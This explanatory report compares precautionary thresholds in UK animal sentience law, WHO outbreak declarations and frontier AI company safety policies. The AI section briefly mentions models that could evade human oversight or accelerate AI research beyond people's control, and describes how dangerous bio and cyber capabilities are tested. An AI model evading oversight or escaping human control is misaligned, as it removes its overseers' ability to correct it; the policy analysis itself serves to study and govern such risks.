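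The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* covers all cephalopods, all decapods and all vertebrates except humans. It set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on whether ministers have paid due regard to a policy's effects on these animals' welfare. The minister must answer a formal report in Parliament within three months, but need not follow the committee's advice. The Act creates no offence of harming a crab and places no duties on fishers, shops or cooks.

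A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation if both Houses of Parliament approve. The Act sets no evidence threshold for this. The official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, say only that the minister may use the power if they consider a type of invertebrate sentient. The older Animal Welfare Act 2006, which does make cruelty an offence, is stricter because ministers can extend it only if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. Birch and colleagues advised that decapods and cephalopods met this test, but the 2006 Act still does not cover them.

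Definitions of "animal" differ between laws, so a scientist needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for the same experiment on a crab. The Animal Sentience Committee calls such differences "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" in its January 2026 opinion, *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*. It wants Parliament to use the 2022 definition throughout animal law and to set up a clear process for reviewing new evidence. The committee's chair notes in a letter that the government does not have to respond, because this is an opinion and not a formal report.

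Britain has adopted Birch's low evidence threshold without much of the response he wanted. His amended ACT calls for welfare measures wherever the law affects the animals, while the 2022 Act mainly requires ministers to consider them.

### Boiling crabs and lobsters alive

The strongest protection for a lobster in Britain may come from rules older than the Act. Regulations on the killing of animals, made for Wales in 2014 and England in 2015, forbid causing avoidable pain, distress or suffering, and their general provisions extend to invertebrates. But they do not specify which ways of killing a lobster cause avoidable suffering.

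In December 2025 the government promised guidance for England, including a statement that live boiling is not acceptable. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) reported that local authorities and inspectors would enforce the rules. Its headline overstated the change, because the government's strategy promised guidance but contained no new ban. The industry's SAGB *crustacean welfare statement* (2026) noted in January that businesses had received no guidance on what the regulations mean in practice.

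Campaigners argue that existing law forbids live boiling. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) reproduces a letter that the Animal Law Foundation and others sent to the Welsh government in July. A competent person can kill a lobster by splitting its whole body in no more than ten seconds, while boiling can take several minutes. The campaigners reason that because a quicker method exists, the suffering from boiling is avoidable and therefore unlawful. Their letter still described the English guidance as a commitment, seven months after the government had made that commitment.

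The argument is sensible, but a restaurant could contest it. The 2022 Act defines "animal" only for its own purposes, so a court applying the killing regulations might want separate evidence that lobsters suffer. Official guidance would make that dispute less likely.

The 2021 review recommended a legal ban on selling live decapods to untrained people, and shops have moved faster than the law. Pressat's *UK Retailers Race Ahead of Live Boiling Ban to Protect Crustacean Welfare* (2026) reports that 19 of 30 companies surveyed by the campaign group Crustacean Compassion had published policies against selling live crustaceans for home cooking.

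### Sentience candidates and the PARC tests

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) has since replaced the question "is it sentient?" with two categories. An animal is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies "a realistic possibility of sentience" that a policymaker would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to let people identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. An animal that falls short is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions.

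Birch's candidates include octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, adult insects and most kinds of decapod. Penaeid shrimps belong to a suborder that he lists only as an investigation priority, along with spiders, snails and their relatives, insect larvae and nematode worms. The 2022 Act therefore gives penaeid shrimps a status that Birch, who led the review behind the Act, now thinks needs more evidence.

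Under ACT, enough evidence led directly to legal protection. Under the newer framework it leads to a duty to consider precautions, which people should then debate through a fair process such as a citizens' panel. Birch suggests that the panel judge each proposal by four tests, known as PARC. A ban on boiling lobsters without stunning them first shows how they might work:

- **Permissibility in principle.** Would the measure itself do something that no benefit could justify? Restricting one method of cooking would not.
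- **Adequacy.** Would it reduce the risk enough? That depends on whether cooks switch to a quick method and learn to use it properly.
- **Reasonable necessity.** Does it impose more than the aim requires? A ban on eating lobster would, if the aim is to prevent slow deaths.
- **Consistency.** Does it fit the way society treats similar risks? A country that forbids cooks to boil live chickens would struggle to defend a different rule for an animal it recognises as sentient.

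Birch considers such a ban proportionate, but offers this as a proposal for a panel to discuss. The new framework handles costly measures better than ACT did, because a panel can match the response to the problem, but it is somewhat less clear than BAR. Two officials can read the same experiments and disagree about whether a possibility is "realistic", whereas under BAR they only had to find one significant result for an indicator on an agreed list.

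### The dispute over insects

Insects are a test of how far a low threshold can go, because people kill them in enormous numbers and use them in much research. A 2022 review applied the eight criteria and found that adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six. That counts as "strong" evidence on the 2021 scale and is higher than true crabs scored.

Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (2025), defend the threshold of five out of eight criteria with a historical comparison. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to warm-blooded animals, including some birds. By their count, the evidence published by the end of 1969 would have met only three of the eight criteria for birds. Anyone who thinks Congress was right to protect birds on that evidence should accept that five criteria are enough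 today.

One objection is that birds were more likely to be sentient in the first place, because they are more like us, so insects could have stronger evidence and still be less likely to be sentient. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent probability for birds and 5 per cent for insects. If the evidence for birds is four times as likely to turn up in a sentient animal as in one that feels nothing, the probability for birds rises to 80 per cent. If the evidence for insects is ten times as likely to turn up in a sentient animal, their probability rises only to about 34 per cent.

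Fischer and colleagues answer that many people in 1970 had good reason, by the standards of the time, to see birds as automata. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because readers who approve of the decision now may be influenced by what scientists have learned since. Congress also excluded birds used in research and farming, so the precedent supports a limited response more clearly than a costly one.

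A score of five does not mean that an animal is more likely than not to be sentient, and Fischer and colleagues don't claim that it does. Rats whose higher brain regions have been disconnected can still protect an injury flexibly, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations. They suggest giving more weight to the most telling criteria, distinguishing evidence that a trait is absent from a lack of evidence, and taking more care when generalizing from one species to another. For example, most of the data on bees, wasps and ants come from fairly large social species, although most species in that order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps.

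The authors have a stake in the question because one worked on the 2021 review and two are directors of the Insect Welfare Research Society. But some sceptics accept their practical conclusion. Shelley Adamo, a biologist who thinks insect pain is unlikely, says she takes precautions with the insects in her laboratory.

Formal regulation would be more burdensome than voluntary care. Fruit flies are among the most widely used laboratory animals, so full legal protection would bring a great deal of research under rules that have never applied to it. Birch would accept this if the evidence supported it, provided governments kept approval procedures simple. He proposes licences for insect farms, which a company could obtain by signing up to a code of good practice and, where necessary, paying for the research needed to write one.

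## The case for acting on early signals: pandemic rules

Health authorities often act on weaker evidence than chemical regulators would accept. World Health Organization (WHO) rules may require a government to report a few unexplained illnesses within days. Supporters of such rules argue that the harm from waiting for better data grows so quickly in an epidemic that even a modest probability of disaster justifies action.

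### What nine days of waiting costs

Suppose 100 people have caught a new infection and the number of cases doubles every three days. Nine days is a short time in which to learn how an unknown virus spreads, but by then there will be 800 cases. By contrast, if a factory releases 100 tonnes of a persistent chemical a year, each year of delay adds another 100 tonnes.

This growth lowers the evidence threshold. Suppose a health authority can contain the outbreak by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, which costs $10 million for 100 cases and $80 million for 800. The authority doesn't yet know whether the infection passes easily between people, and finding out will take nine days of research. If the infection doesn't pass easily, the outbreak will die out on its own.

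Let p be the probability that the infection spreads easily. Acting now costs $10 million whatever the truth is. Waiting has an expected cost of $80 million × p, because the authority will pay only if the danger is real. Acting now is therefore cheaper if p is above 10/80, or 12.5 per cent. More generally, if the wait is t days and cases double every d days, the authority should act at once when p is above 2^(−t/d). With a doubling time of three days, this gives:

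| Days until the answer | Cases multiply by | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 25% |
| 9 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 15 | 32 | 3.1% |

The calculation leaves out the people who fall ill in the meantime. If each of the 700 extra cases does $20,000 worth of harm, the nine-day threshold falls to about 10.6 per cent. Waiting may also make containment impossible. An authority with enough staff to handle 500 cases would run out of capacity in a week. Reporting delays add to the problem. If nine days pass between infection and a confirmed test, 100 confirmed cases today mean that about 800 people are already infected.

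Real outbreaks slow down and stop doubling as people become immune or avoid each other, and a jump in confirmed cases may partly reflect more testing. The argument for acting early is strongest for measures that become more expensive as cases rise, such as contact tracing. Closing every school in a country costs about the same with 100 cases as with 800, so a government has more reason to wait for evidence before closing them.

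### From a local report to an international alarm

The International Health Regulations bind almost every country. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text. National officials must be able to assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, they must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

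Annex 2 of the Regulations is the test for notification. Officials must report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other diseases, including Ebola and cholera, and for illnesses of unknown cause, they answer four questions:

| Question | Examples that point to "yes" |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Health workers are falling ill, or a treatment is failing |
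| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knows the cause, or patients are sicker than expected |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | A patient has recently travelled abroad, or another country has linked cases |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions before, or foreign officials or journalists are asking questions |

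A government must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to two of the questions. A cluster of pneumonia cases could qualify before anyone has shown that the illness spreads between people, because the cause is unknown and foreign journalists have asked about it. Officials who know too little to answer the questions should still consult WHO. WHO can also follow up reports from other sources, and the government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours. Missing evidence therefore leads to more questions, whereas under the American chemical law of 1976 it often meant that regulators did not act.

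WHO applies a stricter test before it declares a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. Under Article 12, WHO's Director-General must consider:

- information from the affected countries
- the Annex 2 questions
- the advice of an Emergency Committee
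- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information
- the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

The Regulations do not say how probable any of these dangers must be, or what makes an event "extraordinary".

The Director-General selects the outside experts on the Emergency Committee, who should include at least one nominated by an affected country. The committee advises, but the Director-General makes the final decision. If the Director-General and the affected government cannot agree within 48 hours on whether an event is an emergency, the Director-General consults the committee and may then declare one over the government's objection.

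After a declaration, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers for fever. The recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them. Countries may take stronger measures, but only if a less restrictive alternative would not protect health equally well. They must base these measures on scientific evidence or, where that is insufficient, on the available information. A country that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours of introducing the measure and review it within three months.

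As in animal sentience law, fairly weak evidence is enough to trigger a limited response. The expiry dates also make a response to a false alarm easier to undo, which justifies a lower threshold when regulators weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of acting too late.

### The COVID-19 and mpox declarations

The Emergency Committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases. Its members were divided, and several thought it was too early to declare an emergency. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare one. When the committee met again on 30 January, China had confirmed 7,711 cases and 18 other countries had reported 83. The virus had also passed between people in several countries outside China. This time the committee supported a declaration, and Tedros made it the same day.

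Confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold between the two meetings. Some of that rise came from wider testing, so it exaggerates how fast the virus was spreading. An independent panel commissioned by WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel thought WHO should have taken a more precautionary approach to the early evidence. But it also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited even after the declaration. Declaring a week earlier would have helped only if governments had used the extra time.

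In 2022 mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, began to spread in many countries where it had been rare. On 23 June the committee reviewed about 3,000 cases in 47 countries and advised against declaring an emergency. It met again on 21 July, when there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories. The members could not reach a consensus, and Tedros said that nine had opposed a declaration and six had supported one. He declared an emergency on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

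Opponents on the committee pointed out that few people had died and that nearly all cases were among men who have sex with men, who might face stigma after a declaration. Supporters thought there was still a chance to stop the disease before it became established in new places or spread to other groups.

Mpox was spreading more slowly than the virus in the earlier example. Cases rose from 3,000 to 16,000 in four weeks, doubling about every 12 days, so waiting another nine days would have multiplied them by about 1.7. By the earlier formula, immediate action is justified only if the probability of serious spread is above about 60 per cent. But the committee had already waited four weeks, and the threshold for a delay that long is about 20 per cent. New cases peaked in August, and WHO ended the emergency in May 2023. The decline does not show that either side was right, because vaccination,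 changes in behaviour and growing immunity could all have reduced cases without a declaration.

### The pandemic emergency level

When COVID-19 emerged, the Regulations did not define a pandemic, as Think Global Health notes. WHO began calling COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, but the word had no legal effect. In June 2024 countries amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". An international emergency reaches this level if an infectious disease causes it and four conditions hold:

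- The disease has spread widely within and between several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and coordinated international action involving whole governments and societies.

The words "high risk" allow the Director-General to act before hospitals are overwhelmed. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They bind every country that did not reject them by a July 2025 deadline (South Centre, 2025), so they do not bind the United States, which rejected them.

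The higher level adds few legal duties by itself, because the amended rules on access to vaccines and medicines apply to both levels. The Pandemic Agreement would give it more practical effect by having participating manufacturers make 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency.

The World Health Assembly, the meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries aim to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly. After that, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it can take effect.

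### The Ebola emergency of 2026

WHO had to choose between the two levels in May 2026. By 16 May, laboratories had confirmed eight cases of Ebola disease in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where armed groups are active. Officials there suspected 246 more cases and 80 deaths. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, for which no approved vaccine or treatment exists. Uganda had confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, both in people who had travelled separately from Congo.

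WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) acknowledges significant uncertainty about how many people had the virus and how far it had spread. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. If the same share of the 246 suspected patients had the disease, there were about 150 cases. This estimate is rough because health workers rarely select patients for testing at random. Two unconnected cases in Kampala also pointed to a larger outbreak than anyone had detected.

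Tedros declared an international emergency on 17 May, after consulting both governments but before convening an Emergency Committee. No Director-General had previously declared one before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him that the event was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. WHO considered the risk high in the region but low worldwide.

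The early declaration did not contain the epidemic. By 18 August Congo had reported about 5,000 cases, and the true number of infections might have been three to four times higher, according to models. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) attributes the continued spread to insecurity, distrust of the authorities and weak delivery of basic measures such as contact tracing. Uganda had stopped the spread within its borders, with no new cases since 16 July. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November. WHO extended the emergency the next day.

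The virus had also been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, so even a quick decision came late. A low threshold is of little use if clinics cannot detect the first cases or health workers cannot reach the patients.

### Scoring influenza viruses before they spread

Scientists try to judge how dangerous an influenza virus is before it causes an outbreak among people. Many influenza viruses circulate in birds, pigs and other animals, and some occasionally infect people without spreading easily between them. The United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compares these viruses using its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool.

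Specialists score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten features. These include how well it attaches to cells in human airways, whether it spreads between laboratory animals, how many people have caught it, and how much immunity the population already has. The CDC then combines the scores into two totals, one for the virus's potential to start spreading easily among people and one for how much harm it would do if that happened.

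For each total, the CDC ranks the features by importance and gives the most important about 29 per cent of the weight, the second 19 per cent and the last 1 per cent. Human infections count most towards the first total, and disease severity towards the second. Suppose a virus scores 4 on every feature, which makes its first total 4. If many more people then catch it from cattle and its score for human infections rises to 7, the first total rises to about 4.9. The same rise in the least important feature would add only 0.03.

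In 2024 the CDC assessed an H5N1 bird flu strain from a Texas dairy worker. The strain scored 5.79 for its potential to spread among people and 6.12 for the harm it could do, and the CDC classes both scores as moderate. A related strain from a wild duck had scored 4.4 and 5.1 two years earlier. Each score applies to a single strain, so a new mutation may require a new assessment.

The scores are not probabilities, so 5.79 does not mean a 58 per cent chance of a pandemic. An H7N9 strain from 2017 scored higher, at 6.5 and 7.5, but did not cause a pandemic. WHO has a similar system, the Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment, which also rates likelihood and impact separately.

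Neither system has a score at which governments must act. Officials use the results to help decide which viruses to study first and which vaccines to prepare. Acting on such early evidence makes sense for measures that cost little compared with a pandemic. In 2024, for example, Finland began offering bird flu vaccine to people whose work exposed them to infected animals, although it had found no human cases. A government would need much stronger evidence to vaccinate everyone.

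### All-or-nothing alarms, penalties and politics

One objection is that declaring an emergency is all-or-nothing, while the evidence usually builds up gradually. The committee that divided over COVID-19 in January 2020 raised this objection and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A single alarm can also lose credibility if people come to think it was unnecessary, as critics said of the responses to influenza in 1976 and 2009.

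The committee had wanted an alert level below the existing alarm, but the new pandemic emergency level is above it. A better defence of the system is that the response can vary even when the declaration does not. In its May 2026 Ebola advice, WHO asked Congo and Uganda to isolate patients and screen departing travellers, asked their neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams, and told more distant countries that they did not need to screen arriving passengers. WHO also rates the risk separately for each country, for the region and for the world. An intermediate alert would still be useful when experts are worried but not yet convinced.

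A more serious objection is that countries can suffer for reporting early. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Suppose a government expects to lose $300 million from such bans if it reports an outbreak, and thinks the outbreak has a 60 per cent chance of dying out unnoticed. Staying silent would save it $180 million on average, while neighbouring countries would bear much of the risk. Chemical companies can have a similar incentive not to test their products.

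Fear of restrictions can also affect the experts. In June 2019, an Emergency Committee declined for the third time to recommend declaring an emergency over an earlier Ebola outbreak in Congo, although the virus had reached Uganda. Its acting chair said a declaration would bring little benefit and might do harm by leading to travel and trade restrictions. That harm is not part of the definition of an emergency, so the committee was letting the likely response influence its view of whether the evidence was sufficient. It did not recommend an emergency until July.

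The Regulations offer reporting countries some protection. WHO generally may not share a government's notification with other countries until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met another specified condition. It can also ask a country to reconsider excessive restrictions. In the Ebola statement, WHO told countries not to close their borders, because closures push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

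These protections are weak in practice. *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) lists poor compliance among the main problems with the Regulations. The amendments created a committee to improve compliance, but the committee is not allowed to punish anyone. They also set up a financial mechanism to help countries pay for surveillance and response. Compensating countries for trade they lose after an honest report would address the incentive to hide outbreaks more directly, but the amendments do not provide for that.

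Critics also worry about political influence. Governments elect the Director-General, and an affected country can nominate an expert to the committee and present its case there. Many critics accused WHO of deferring to China in January 2020. Under the Regulations, however, an affected government cannot postpone the committee's meeting or veto a declaration, and WHO must publish the committee's membership and views.

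The mpox declaration showed that WHO's Director-General can overrule a divided committee, but this leaves much to one person's judgement. The Director-General could make the decision easier to check by publishing an estimate of how fast the outbreak is growing and how much worse it would probably get while WHO waited for better evidence.

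## How frontier AI policies define dangerous capabilities

AI companies and lawmakers are trying to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards before it has contributed to any disaster, whereas health authorities can judge an outbreak by the people already ill. Their rules cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main worries are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or mount large cyberattacks, or could speed up AI research until people can no longer control it.

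Companies wrote most of the thresholds now in use. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to say which severe risks they would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies. These policies later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI.

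### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a probability and size of harm above which a risk is unacceptable.

| | Compute | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Arithmetic operations in training | What a model can do, or help someone do | How likely harm is, and how large |
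| When developers can know it | Before training starts | During and after training, by testing | Only as an estimate |
| How it misses harm | A small, efficient model turns out to be dangerous | Testers fail to bring out an ability | Nobody thought of the danger |
| How it raises false alarms | A large model can do nothing dangerous | Few people could turn the ability into harm | Guessed inputs are too high |

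The computation needed to train a model is easy to predict. As a rule of thumb, each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model processes in training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁵, operations. Like the tonnage bands in European chemical law, this figure is easy to check but only loosely related to danger.

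The link between training computation and capability also weakens over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Training computation also excludes the computation a finished model uses to answer a question, although using more of it often produces better answers.

Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but they don't account for who can use the model. Suppose a company lets only vetted customers use a model, then publishes its weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. The model's abilities stay the same, but the risk rises because unvetted users can now remove its safeguards. Only a risk threshold reflects that difference, and applying one requires estimating what those users will do.

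### Which laws count computation

The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and so belongs in this group. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users.

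California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The model in the example above would fall under the European presumption but not under either American law.

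All three laws use computation mainly to decide which companies to regulate, and leave those companies to say which abilities are dangerous. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a separate document in May on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept its own policy as the foundation.

The two American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the laws' threshold but not OpenAI's. Neither definition sets a minimum probability of harm, so neither is a complete risk threshold.

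### Biological and chemical weapons

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it.

The second threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists to develop a new weapon. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist from design to deployment of a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

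OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses "critical capability levels". Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, gives their wording. The main differences are in who receives the help and what the company compares it with:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model adds | Compared with |
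|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Not stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded, well-trained team | The work of a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI High | Novices with basic relevant training | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
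| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | A highly dangerous new threat, or a full production cycle without people | Not stated |
| Google critical level | Groups with low to medium resources | Extra expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

The choice of baseline matters because models improve in small steps. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, and each year's best model adds one percentage point. After five years the chance is 6 per cent, but a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a dangerous increase. Comparing every model with the fixed 2021 baseline would show the full five-point rise. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider what other public models can already do, so its release decisions can still depend on a moving baseline.

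Showing that a model has reached any of these levels is difficult because researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon. Companies can instead have experts question the model, or run trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose 5 per cent of novices succeed unaided and 15 per cent succeed with the model. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. With 20 in each group, they would probably miss the difference. Even if they detected it, the company would still have to decide whether ten more successes per hundred counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

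Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold is even harder to test. A direct trial would need well-funded teams and some of the world's few hundred specialists, so a company would have to rely mostly on expert judgement. Even a perfect trial could not show on its own whether a model had reached Google's level, because expected harm also depends on how many groups would try and how much damage they would do. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

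### Cyberattacks

Hacking ability is easier to test directly. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal.

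Testers can build a simulated company network and see whether the model breaks in. Success shows a real ability, but they still have to judge whether the network was "reasonably hardened" and how many systems count as "many". It is especially hard to rule out that a model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical. In August 2026, the company reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not do so for a forthcoming model.

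Google's cyber level again depends on extra harm at severe scale, so a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google's. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that the company postponed a decision on one in an earlier version of its policy and dropped the category in the 2026 rewrite.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The research thresholds concern no particular weapon. If AI greatly accelerates its own development, all the other dangerous abilities may arrive before anyone has prepared safeguards. The companies test for this in two ways, by asking how much human work a model can replace and how much faster progress has become:

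| Policy | Work replaced | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Double the earlier rate |
| OpenAI High | As useful as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No separate test |
| OpenAI Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
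| Google | Any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at comparable cost | Substantially faster than historical rates |

Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level can each be met if a model can replace researchers or if progress becomes fast enough, while Google treats these as two separate levels. If progress became three times as fast but no model could yet replace the researchers, Anthropic's threshold could be met but OpenAI's Critical level would not. Google's wording would leave it unclear whether one of its levels had been reached.

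"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when that gain takes only one year. The rate must be double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

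Suppose the fastest past progress was ninefold a year, and progress would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since two threefold gains make a ninefold one, but no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing progress, and this may be only the old trend continuing.

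Nobody can observe how fast a company's research would have gone without AI, so any evidence that AI has doubled its pace relies on an estimate. Anthropic's standard of proof partly allows for this by requiring only that the company "observe or expect" the doubling and that automation be a plausible cause of much of it. Anthropic can therefore act on a forecast, as it did in November 2026, when it determined that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected (Zinner, 2026, in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). OpenAI's speed test requires months of sustained acceleration, so the evidence is firmer but arrives after the change has begun. Its alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning.

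Outsiders may still struggle to check such a forecast. METR saw private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and found that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research AI performs. This would help, but that share doesn't measure how fast the research is progressing. AI could do half of a company's research while the half that people still do limits overall progress.

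### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI has the most direct rule for when it must act. A model that reaches the High level in the biological or cyber category needs adequate safeguards against misuse before release, while one that reaches High in self-improvement needs only stronger security. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

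Google sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level, and reaching it prompts a closer look and a response plan. A "tracked" level covers significant but less severe harm from weapons or from models that could evade human oversight. At a critical level, Google also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and concedes that this often involves "some level of subjective analysis".

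Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At its research threshold, it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a state-backed group could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic will not commit to meeting the industry standard if other developers do not, arguing that less careful competitors would then set the pace of AI development.

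### Putting thresholds in terms of expected harm

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, then use that figure to help set its capability thresholds. The company would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They thought regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

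Companies have mostly skipped the first step, which is to state a quantitative risk tolerance. Without one, nobody can say whether a capability threshold is too high or too low for the risk a company is willing to accept. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, assessed twelve company policies against 65 criteria and found this omission in nearly all of them. The policies scored between 8 and 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

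In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' different wordings into a common unit, which for cyberattacks and biological weapons is expected harm per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success. They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm AI adds.

Here is their method applied to an invented type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The attacker can get in by tricking an employee, which works 20 per cent of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 10 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9), or 28 per cent. The attacker must then spread through the network and lock the data, so the three probabilities are multiplied:

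| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Gets in | 28% | 28% |
| Spreads through the network | 25% | 40% |
| Locks the data | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds overall | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Successful attacks | 350 | 672 |
| Harm at $5 million each | $1.75 billion | $3.36 billion |

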